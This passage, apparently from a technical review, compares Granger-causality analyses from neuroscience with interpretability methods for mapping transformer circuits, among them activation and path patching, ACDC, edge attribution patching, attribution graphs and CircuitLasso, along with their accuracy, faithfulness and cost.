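Granger analysis may have missed the connection from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall partly because of the data used. Jonas and Kording analysed 100 one-millisecond stretches of each game. If the accumulator sent little to the registers during those stretches, its activity could not have improved the forecast.

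Pooling is a more basic limitation, because the combined signal shows how many transistors in an area are switching but not which ones. Two different numbers in a register could produce the same amount of switching but affect the accumulator quite differently. Jonas and Kording also smoothed each signal slightly over time, which can affect GC too. *On the Sensitivity of Granger* (2019) shows mathematically that some filters can eliminate GC from one set of signals to another.

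The chip's clock could also cause errors. It coordinates activity across the whole chip, and another of Jonas and Kording's analyses found patterns that closely followed it. Like the crab's rhythm, the clock could make activity in one area predict activity in another, but they did not test whether it caused the false decoder link.

None of this shows how GC would perform on individual transistors. They form about 12.3 million ordered pairs. Because the simulation has no randomness, many signals would also be exact functions of others, which can make conditional GC miss real influences, as it can in a fully recorded transformer.

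Even a perfect map would not have explained the chip. An arrow from the registers to the accumulator is correct, but it doesn't show whether the chip is adding, subtracting or copying. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring diagram, but the algorithms they used to find structure in it didn't show how the chip computes.

Disabling transistors one at a time did not explain how the chip worked either. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one.

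Those 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and the others did not, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The 1,565 that had no effect may still be useful, because this test could not detect a transistor that matters only after the first frame. Removing a transistor can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not what the transistor does. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

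### Errors from fitting two regressions

The crab and the chip each provide only one wiring diagram, but simulations let researchers choose the wiring and change one property at a time. In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective* (2017), Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon used simulations to raise two objections to GC, one about the accuracy of its estimates and the other about what it measures even when the estimate is perfect.

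Their first simulation had three signals, with signal 1 driving signal 2 and signal 2 driving signal 3. They calculated GC separately for each frequency, which neuroscientists often do because brain signals contain rhythms of different speeds. The usual method fits the restricted and full regressions separately. Faes, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated this simulation 100 times and confirmed that this method gives unreliable estimates. With three lags, the correct number for the full system, the estimates were strongly biased. With 20 lags, they varied greatly from one simulation to the next.

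The trouble comes from the regression that leaves the source out. Take a system in which one lag is enough:

- X(t) = 0.9 X(t−1) + noise of variance 1
- Y(t) = X(t−1) + noise of variance 1

If the forecast of Y uses X(t−1), its error variance is 1. Without X, the best forecast uses all of Y's past values, because each carries noisy information about X's past. With unlimited lags, the error variance is 2.48, so the true Granger causality (GC) is ln 2.48, or 0.91. With only one lag, the error variance is 2.68, which gives a GC of 0.99, which is too high. Adding lags reduces this bias but makes the estimates more variable.

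The solution is to fit only the full model and calculate from it how well Y's own past would predict Y. When Faes and colleagues did this with a state-space model, the estimates closely followed the true values and were negligible where there was no link.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, found the same improvement in 10,000 simulated series of 500 observations. The single regression had much less bias and variance than two separate ones, except in long series, where both methods became more accurate. They noted that their widely used software already used a single regression.

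In *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, Stokes and Purdon (2017) accepted that fitting a single regression solves the problem, and corrected their earlier claims about the software. They added that many researchers still fitted two regressions, probably without knowing the risks. This is a good reason to check the methods of older GC studies, but it is no longer an argument against GC itself.

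### The target's own behaviour

Stokes and Purdon did not withdraw their second objection, that GC does not reflect how the target behaves by itself. In their second simulation, a source with a rhythm of 50 cycles per second drove a target with a natural rhythm of 10, 30 or 50. These three systems behave very differently, but GC from source to target was identical in all of them. Faes and colleagues reran this simulation too and got the same result.

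A system without rhythms shows why. Let X be independent noise with variance 1, and let

Y(t) = a Y(t−1) + X(t−1) + noise of variance 0.25

where a is between 0 and 1 and determines how much of Y carries over to the next step. Y's own past accounts for the carried-over part in both forecasts. The error variance is 1.25 without X and 0.25 with it, so GC is ln 5, or 1.61, whatever the value of a.

However, the effect of changing X differs between these systems. If a is 0, raising X by 1 for a single step raises Y by 1 for a single step. If a is 0.9, the same change makes Y higher by 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on over successive steps, for a total of 10. GC is the same for these systems, so it doesn't measure how much X matters to Y over time.

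This is consistent with the crab study, where the target neuron's properties did affect GC. In the equation above, the amount Y carries over is separate from how strongly Y responds to X, and of the two, only the response strength affects GC. In a real neuron, the same properties can influence both.

Barnett and colleagues replied that the objection misunderstands what GC is for. They say GC measures directed information flow, while methods such as dynamic causal modelling (DCM) are for identifying the physical mechanism. The two sides of the fMRI dispute had agreed on much the same distinction by 2013. Faes and colleagues found it "absolutely reasonable" that the measure does not depend on the target's own rhythm. They recommend combining it with the target's frequency spectrum to show how much of the target's activity at each frequency comes from the source.

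Stokes and Purdon accepted the distinction in principle, but doubted that researchers would respect it when they had to explain what an "information flow" meant. Their doubt is reasonable, because a researcher looking for a circuit wants to know what produces the target's behaviour. GC leaves out part of that by design, so improving the estimate won't supply it.

In a separate letter, *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) named what they considered the real difficulties, including relationships that change over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise, slow sampling and pooled signals.

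### Slow dynamics and measurement noise

Friston, Bastos and colleagues (2014), in *Granger causality revisited*, had already examined two difficulties using a detailed model of brain activity. They simulated two areas of cortex, each with four groups of neurons, with a connection only from the first area to the second. They calculated the GC that a researcher would obtain with a very large amount of data, so random error did not affect the results.

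With little measurement noise, Granger causality (GC) correctly showed influence from the first area to the second and none in the other direction. Strengthening this forward connection raised the GC value, and GC also detected a backward connection when one was added.

Next, they made the neurons respond more strongly to their inputs. Disturbances then took longer to die away than the sixteenth of a second the regression covered, and a false backward link appeared. Calculating GC from the signals' frequency spectra, which doesn't require fitting a regression with a fixed number of lags, did not produce this error.

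Measurement noise was harder to deal with. As it increased, GC in the true direction fell and false backward influence appeared. The alternative method also failed. One reason noise can make a link appear reversed is that the target may retain information about the source that the noisy recording of the source has lost, so the target's past helps forecast the source.

Friston and colleagues proposed using dynamic causal modelling to estimate the noise separately from the neural activity, then calculating Granger causality from the fitted model. They present this as a proof of principle, and it requires a good model of both the noise and the activity. They also say that the noise levels that caused the failure were high compared with typical electrical recordings. Saved activations have no measurement noise, so this failure should not affect them.

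### Which failures can a better method repair?

More data reduces random error, but it can make a systematic error look more convincing. Shorten and colleagues showed this with a simulated neuron that received 6, 12 or 18 background inputs. They tested another source that was not connected to the neuron but whose firing rate rose and fell with those of the inputs. With 1,000 or more spikes from the neuron, the older estimate of transfer entropy produced a false link in all 30 simulations. Their new method produced false links only at the expected rate, but it missed more than half of the real inhibitory links when there were 18 background inputs.

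The problems in these tests differ in whether more recordings of the same kind would help, and in what else might:

| Problem | Would more data help? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and variance from fitting two regressions | Yes, if the number of lags also grows | Fit one full model |
| False link from the crab's rhythm | No, with the same model and window | Model the timing of the spikes |
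| Activity that outlasts the chosen lags | No, with the same lags | Use more lags or a method without a fixed number |
| Measurement noise | No | Model the noise, if enough is known about it |
| Pooled signals | No | Record the parts separately |
| An unrecorded common driver | No | Record the driver or intervene |
| GC does not give connection strength or function | No | Measure something else |

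A better analysis of the same recordings can fix the first three problems, and sometimes the fourth. The others require different recordings, an intervention or a different question. This division isn't strict, because extra assumptions can sometimes reduce the errors caused by missing signals. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* finds that unrecorded activity causes systematic errors when it is correlated over time, especially in strongly connected networks. Favouring explanations with few links can reduce these errors.

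Sometimes very different networks fit the same recordings. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model to recordings from motor cortex. A network with no connections between its neurons fitted about as well as one with strong connections, because different external inputs could compensate. In an artificial network, *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* found around 4,500 sets of connection weights that produced approximately the same target responses.

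Those two studies matched overall activity or steady responses, so recordings of moment-to-moment changes might rule out some of the alternatives, though repeating the same measurements would not.

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, studied methods for inferring connections from activity in general, not only GC, in networks whose connections form strong loops. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the results are biased no matter how much data the researcher has, even with recordings from every neuron.

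Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the errors to a mismatch between how the network behaves and the model used to analyse it. Strong loops make many neurons' activity highly correlated. If the model is slightly wrong, it can't fully account for those correlations through the real connections, so it adds false ones. A single forward pass through a transformer has no loops, but its activations are also highly correlated and a linear regression is not an exact model of them, so the same kind of error is possible.

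As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network's activity with a simple input and recording while the network is still far from its usual state. In comments quoted by Medical Xpress (2020), they say that with enough of this data, even simple correlations could reveal the connections much better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. The suppressive input is a crude intervention, since the researcher doesn't need to control each neuron separately.

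## How do interventions find a circuit?

A suppressive input changes a whole network at once, but in a transformer, a researcher can intervene on a single activation and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares how a model handles two similar inputs, one clean and one corrupted. The clean input here is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts it by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". No name is repeated, so the model has little reason to prefer "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

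To test one attention head, a researcher can:

1. Run the clean sentence, saving the head's output and the score difference.
2. Run the corrupted sentence and save its score difference.
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the head's output with the one from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from there.
4. Compare the new score difference with the first two.

The normalised effect is

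(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 1.9 in the patched run. The effect is (1.9 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.4, so patching this one head restores 40% of the lost preference for "Mary". A head that makes no difference has an effect of 0. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1, because some heads reduce the preference for the right answer.

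The researcher can also patch in the other direction, putting the corrupted output into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this noising, and calls patching clean output into the corrupted run denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

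Restoring activations in a corrupted run and corrupting them in a clean run can give opposite results. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, restoring one recovers it, but corrupting one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting one breaks the behaviour.

### What does a patching effect establish?

In the example, the corrupted and patched runs differ only in the head's output and whatever follows from it, so no common driver can explain the change in the score. The change is a causal effect, but a narrow one. For these sentences, replacing the value the head takes when "Sally" appears with the value it takes when "John" is repeated raises this score difference by 1.4.

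Patching results can change with the pair of sentences or the replacement value. Patching also can't detect the role of information that is the same in both sentences. A head that registers only that somebody is giving something away has the same output in both runs, so patching it has an effect of 0 even if the model's answer depends on it.

The effect also doesn't show what information the head carries, so Wang and colleagues changed one property of the sentence at a time to find out. They replaced the outputs of the heads that detect the repeated name with outputs from sentences where that name first appeared in a different position. The score difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the later heads that pass this signal on. When they changed the name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore seem to carry information mainly about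 where the repeated name was, rather than which name it was.

The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general method. The researcher writes down a simple procedure that the model might be following, then makes the same swap in the procedure and the model and checks whether their answers agree. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of carrying the one in 17 + 25. Replacing the carried 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47 makes the procedure return 32 instead of 42. If a set of activations holds the carried digit, patching in their values from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32 too.

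In Llama-3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, patching the best set of activations found gave the matching answer 66% of the time. Patching can thus test an explanation of what an activation means, but someone has to propose the explanation first.

### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, every later part that reads its output can change, so the effect combines the head's direct influence on the answer with its influence through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these two influences.

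To test the connection from head A to a later head B, the researcher first runs the original sentence and one with different names, saving the activations. The third run uses the original sentence with A's output from the other one, while every other head keeps its original output. The researcher records what B would receive. In the fourth run, B receives that input, everything else up to that point is as in the original run, and the later layers respond normally. If the score difference falls, the model was using the connection. (The feed-forward blocks between A and B can also respond, so "direct" here means only that no other head is involved.)

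Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the name-completion circuit backwards from the output. Their second sentence had the same structure but three unrelated names. Patching the direct path to the output revealed three heads that pushed the output strongly towards "Mary", the name movers, and two that pushed it strongly away from "Mary". They then found four heads, in layers 7 and 8, that affect a name mover's query, the part of its input that determines where it attends. One step further back, they found the heads that detect the repeated name.

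*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths, so a researcher can test a whole explanation at once. The researcher keeps the original input on the paths that are important according to the explanation and uses another input on all the rest. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour shouldn't change.

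They tried this on induction heads, which complete repeated text. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model can use the earlier "Nathan" to predict "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses that mark to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. In a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks, this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding paths through other first-layer heads and removing some unnecessary ones raised the figure to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect unexplained.

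### Automated search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards through the model. For each connection, ACDC substitutes the value from the corrupted input and measures how much further the model's output probabilities move from their original values. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently.

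Researchers tested ACDC on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier work had already found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the published circuit.

ACDC tests each connection with the earlier removals still in place, so it can detect when a connection matters only because another is gone. But this means the order of the tests can change the result. The replacement value can also affect it. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but found the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros.

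The search is also slow because it takes one forward pass per connection, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. This is more than the 9,504 pairs of heads because they include connections involving the feed-forward blocks, the input and the output, and count connections to each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

### Estimating every connection at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running each patch by using gradients. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take the change in an earlier part's output between the clean and corrupted runs, then multiply it by the slope of the score with respect to the later part's input:

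EAP score of A → B = (A's corrupted output − A's clean output) × slope of the score with respect to B's input, in the clean run

(The outputs are vectors, so this is a dot product.) The formula estimates how much the score would change if the researcher patched only this connection, from its clean value to its corrupted one. It assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the two values. The method runs one forward pass on each of the two sentences and a backward pass on the clean one.

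EAP can miss a connection that affects the score. Suppose the score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the connection's effect as 0.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over inputs that gradually change from corrupted to clean. With five steps, the activation in the example takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −0.6, much closer to the true −1. More steps would bring the estimate closer.

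In a real model, adding steps doesn't guarantee that EAP-IG will correctly estimate the effect of patching a connection. EAP-IG blends the word vectors of the two sentences, which changes every activation in the model at once, whereas patching a connection changes only that connection and what follows from it. Even with infinitely many steps, EAP-IG would average slopes from a different series of states than the model passes through as the connection is gradually patched.

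Both methods can find useful circuits despite inaccurate scores. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak match (R² = 0.27). EAP also tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. Yet it was generally better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated better with real patching than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on all six tasks, but its errors were not consistently smaller. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important connections correctly. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they included 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection from the input to the first feed-forward block too low. EAP-IG avoided this error. On the name-completion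 task, though, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by real patching quickly passed 80%.

Newer methods try to improve the estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the slopes with coefficients that treat attention weights and some other nonlinear steps as constants. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of real patching from 0.006 to 0.956, with no extra passes. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for how the slope changes. Plain attribution patching had underestimated the effect of one important head in the name-completion circuit by a factor of 4.4.

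### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs connect learned features instead of heads and feed-forward blocks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the feed-forward outputs at that layer and all later ones.

When these features replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. To study a particular prompt more closely, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, and hold the attention weights and normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. The altered model then gives exactly the original output. Each feature's input also becomes a simple sum, in which each earlier feature contributes

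its activation × a fixed weight

These contributions are the graph's connections. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their first letters. The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

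An exact match in output doesn't guarantee that the original model works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore intervene on the original model, pushing its activations in a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They report that the results generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

Fixing the attention weights also hides why the model attends where it does. In the name-completion task, such a graph would show "Mary" reaching the output but would probably not show how the repeated "John" shifts the name movers' attention to "Mary".

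### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it can do the task without the rest of the model. Hanna and colleagues test this by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted sentence. They calculate faithfulness with the same ratio as the normalised effect, so 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the corrupted sentence.

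Wang and colleagues instead replaced the heads outside their circuit with average outputs. The whole model's average score difference was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance. But a cruder circuit came within 0.1, even though it left out the heads that lower the right answer's score and the backups that take over when name movers fail. Faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit matches the whole model's performance, would therefore not have favoured the better explanation on its own.

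Completeness is a stricter requirement. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, and either is enough. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful. If a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, however, the model still answers correctly and the circuit does not. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if, for every set of parts K that it contains, this difference is small:

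| performance of circuit without K − performance of model without K |

The circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million possible subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst cases found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score difference. The circuit is therefore missing something that matters when certain heads are removed.

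Faithfulness also depends on the values that replace the activations outside the circuit. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compared six search methods on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. One variant of EAP produced a circuit that scored 1.00 when corrupted activations replaced everything outside it, but only 0.22 when zeros were used instead.

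Another of the six methods scored 0.89 and 1.00 on these tests, yet its 15 top-ranked components included none of the heads in the published circuit. Twelve of the 15 were feed-forward blocks, which Wang and colleagues had not patched, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

### How do the methods compare?

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, scores circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It has two main measures:

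- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average faithfulness across these sizes. Higher is better.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1. Lower is better.

A circuit that leaves out the heads that reduce the preference for "Mary" can show a stronger preference for her than the whole model does. If faithfulness were 1.3 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.3, higher than an exact copy of the model would score, but CMD would be 0.3. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining what the model does.

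The table gives CMD on the name-completion task for three models. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Real patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
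| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Real patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is so slow. Patching also tests each connection alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands together.

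Information flow routes is the only method in the table, apart from random scoring, that uses neither interventions nor gradients. It keeps a connection if one part's output closely resembles the next part's input. On the three ordinary models it did much worse than EAP-IG, and on Gemma-2 it barely beat random scores. It matched EAP-IG on the known circuit, but that is a single case. The method compares vectors rather than forecasting one activation from another, so these results don't show how well a Granger-style regression would do.

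Combining methods has since improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a mixture of EAP variants and a slower pruning method raised CPR on GPT-2 small's name-completion task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43, so on average its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the model did. CMD stayed at 0.03. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and achieved some of the best CMD scores. However, its CMD on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 was worse than EAP-IG's, at 0.45 against 0.14.

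Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. The correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies* beat EAP and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used RelP's coefficients in place of ordinary slopes and reports that these coefficients also work well for connections between large components. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its method, JuntaLearner, with another recent one, Matryoshka Attribution. JuntaLearner did better on CMD and Matryoshka Attribution did better on CPR, but most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead came from circuits that exceeded the model's own performance.

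### What does each method cost?

These are approximate costs for one pair of sentences in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching, one connection | 4 | 0 |
| Real patching, every connection | 32,493 | 0 |
| ACDC | about 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP or RelP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 | 5 |
| EAP-IG that blends activations layer by layer | about 60 | about 60 |
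| Attribution graph, after training the transcoder | 1 | one per feature in the graph |
| Regression on recordings, before fitting | 1 (one sentence) | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so EAP takes about as much as four forward passes and EAP-IG about as much as 16. Recording activations for a regression takes one. That is far less computation than real patching, but only about 4 to 16 times less per sentence than gradient methods, and fitting the regression uses up some of that saving.

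In Seth and colleagues' comparison, which used 256 examples to find each circuit and 256 to test it, EAP took 66 seconds, EAP-IG 87 seconds and ACDC 55 minutes. ACDC also scored poorly, partly because the comparison forced its results into a circuit of fixed size. On a model this small, a method that replaced EAP-IG would save about a minute.

Preparing the sentences may take more work than running them through the model. EAP and EAP-IG need matched pairs with the same number of tokens and a known right and wrong answer, and Seth and colleagues call these pairs the practical bottleneck for new tasks. A regression can use ordinary text, which is probably a larger advantage than the passes it saves.

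Testing a finished circuit for faithfulness takes little compute, however the researcher found it. For each pair of sentences, one forward pass of the whole model on the corrupted sentence supplies the corrupted activations and score, and another on the clean sentence supplies the clean score. A third pass runs the circuit with the corrupted activations everywhere else in the model. Three passes per pair are enough whether the circuit has 50 connections or 5,000, so a researcher could test a map made by regression in the same way.

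## Can regression on recorded activations match interventions?

Yin and colleagues built circuit maps by regression and compared them with maps from EAP and EAP-IG, using small transformers whose circuits were already known. Their method, CircuitLasso, made slightly more errors than EAP-IG and took a third of the time. But the circuits were very small and clean, which probably helped the regression.

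### How CircuitLasso works

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the size of every coefficient, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Yin and colleagues average each recorded activation over the tokens of each input, use the lasso to regress it on all the averaged activations from earlier attention and feed-forward blocks, and keep the links whose coefficients are not zero.

Let H be the table of averaged activations, with a row for each activation and a column for each input, and let A hold the coefficients. The method chooses A to minimise

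‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The first term is the total squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. Suppose two uncorrelated sources would have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.05 in an ordinary regression, and the penalty lowers each by up to 0.10. The first source stays on the map with a coefficient of 0.20, while the second disappears because its coefficient becomes 0.

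Unlike Granger causality, CircuitLasso doesn't use the target's own past as a predictor. It also takes the direction of every link from the architecture, by setting all coefficients from later blocks to earlier ones to zero, so the data determine only which of the permitted links exist. Like conditional Granger causality, it measures only what each source adds to the prediction beyond the other sources.

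Statisticians studied this kind of problem long before language model researchers did. In *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Shojaie and Michailidis (2009) showed that a causal graph is much easier to find when the order of the variables is known, because the search splits into a separate lasso regression for each variable after the first. They list recordings over time among the applications. But they proved that the ordinary lasso reliably finds the right links only under stringent conditions.

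For example, suppose components A and B vary independently, each with variance 1, and a later component Y adds them together. Another component, C, also adds A and B before Y runs, but no component uses C's output. The lasso can predict Y perfectly from A and B, with a coefficient of 1 on each and a total penalty of 2λ. It can also predict Y perfectly from C alone. If all the sources are first scaled to variance 1, this takes a single coefficient of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The lasso therefore reports a false link from C to Y and misses the real links from A and B.

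Shojaie and Michailidis recommend an adaptive lasso, which fits the data once and then refits it with heavier penalties on the links that looked weak. This method needs milder conditions, but it would not help here, because the first fit already gives A and B coefficients of zero. Their proofs also assume that each variable has its own independent noise, which activations lack.

### Building a transformer with a known circuit

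Nobody knows the complete circuit behind any behaviour of an ordinary language model, so researchers build models with known circuits. The tool Tracr turns a short program directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike in a trained model. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a new transformer to work the same way as the one Tracr produces.

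They first match each part of the Tracr model's circuit to a part of the new model. Training then combines three goals:

- When they replace a circuit part's activation with its value from another input, in both models, the two should give the same output.
- When they do this to a part of the new model outside the circuit, its output should not change.
- Without any replacements, the new model should do the task correctly.

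The main models were trained until they met the first two goals on every example in a separate validation set. The collection has 86 transformers. Yin and colleagues used the 16 main ones, which do simple tasks such as spotting spam keywords or removing consecutive repeats, and a name-completion model. That model has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified version of the circuit researchers had found in GPT-2 small.

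When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from another input, some parts outside these circuits did affect the output. They say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

### How accurate were the maps?

The researchers measured errors by structural Hamming distance, the number of links one must add, remove or reverse to turn a map into the true circuit. The architecture fixes the direction of each link, so the distance is the number of false links plus the number of missed ones.

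Across all 17 models, CircuitLasso had an average distance of 3.16, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. It took 16.3 seconds per model, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG and 33.7 for EAP. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had the lowest distance, at 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

These distances are hard to judge without knowing how many links there were to find. The 16 main circuits have 53 links, and nine of the circuits have only two each. A map with no links would miss all 53, giving an average distance of 53/16, or 3.31. The table compares this empty map with the three methods on the same 16 models, using totals calculated from Yin and colleagues' results for each model.

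| Method | Real links found, out of 53 | False links | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 23 | 7 | 2.35 |
| EAP-IG | 27 | 9 | 2.19 |
| EAP | 17 | 14 | 3.08 |
| Empty map | 0 | 0 | 3.31 |

CircuitLasso improved on the empty map, which reports no links, by about one link per model. It did better than the empty map on 11 models, equally well on two and worse on three. EAP was barely better than the empty map. Every method missed at least one link in each of the 16 models. Since the methods work so differently, part of this shortfall may come from how the comparison defined the links.

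Still, about three quarters of the links that CircuitLasso reported were real. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) compares each map with a random one that has the same number of links, because some measures improve when a map is simply too sparse or too dense. The same check would be useful here. Suppose 2 of 30 possible links are real. A map with one random link would be right one time in 15, and its average distance from the true map would be 2.87, compared with 2 for an empty map. Since most of its links were real, CircuitLasso should easily beat a random map, but an empty map is harder to beat.

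The results look much less encouraging for the name-completion model, whose task is the closest to ordinary language. The averages over 16 and 17 models imply a distance of about 16 on this model for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG. They imply about 12 for EAP, which did best here despite doing worst overall.

Yin and colleagues describe their result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy" and say they are claiming comparable accuracy, not statistical equivalence. That claim is fair for EAP-IG, since CircuitLasso had the same average distance on 12 of the 16 main models and was worse by at most one link on the other four. But EAP-IG found only half of the links, so matching it is a modest achievement.

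Missed links made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, 75% of EAP-IG's and 72% of EAP's. Yin and colleagues consider false links generally more harmful in practice, but that depends on how a researcher uses the map. If the researcher uses it to choose candidates for later intervention, a false link leads to one extra test, while a missed link may never be tested.

### What made the task easier?

Some of CircuitLasso's advantages, such as the known order of computation and noise-free recordings, would carry over to a full-sized language model, but others come from the benchmark.

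The most important is probably how the models treat parts outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues say that their training makes these parts constant on the task's inputs. A constant activation cannot predict anything, so there would be few misleading correlations for a regression to find. (Strictly, the training goal requires only that these parts not affect the output, so some could still vary.)

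GPT-2 small is much less tidy. Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one part at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed. In their own name-completion model, replacing a typical circuit part changed 99% of answers, while replacing parts outside the circuit changed almost none. In GPT-2 small, the averages were 2.8% for parts in the published circuit and 0.9% for other parts, and some of the other parts had larger effects than some in the circuit. (They left out the first feed-forward block, which changed nearly every answer but which the original study had not examined.)

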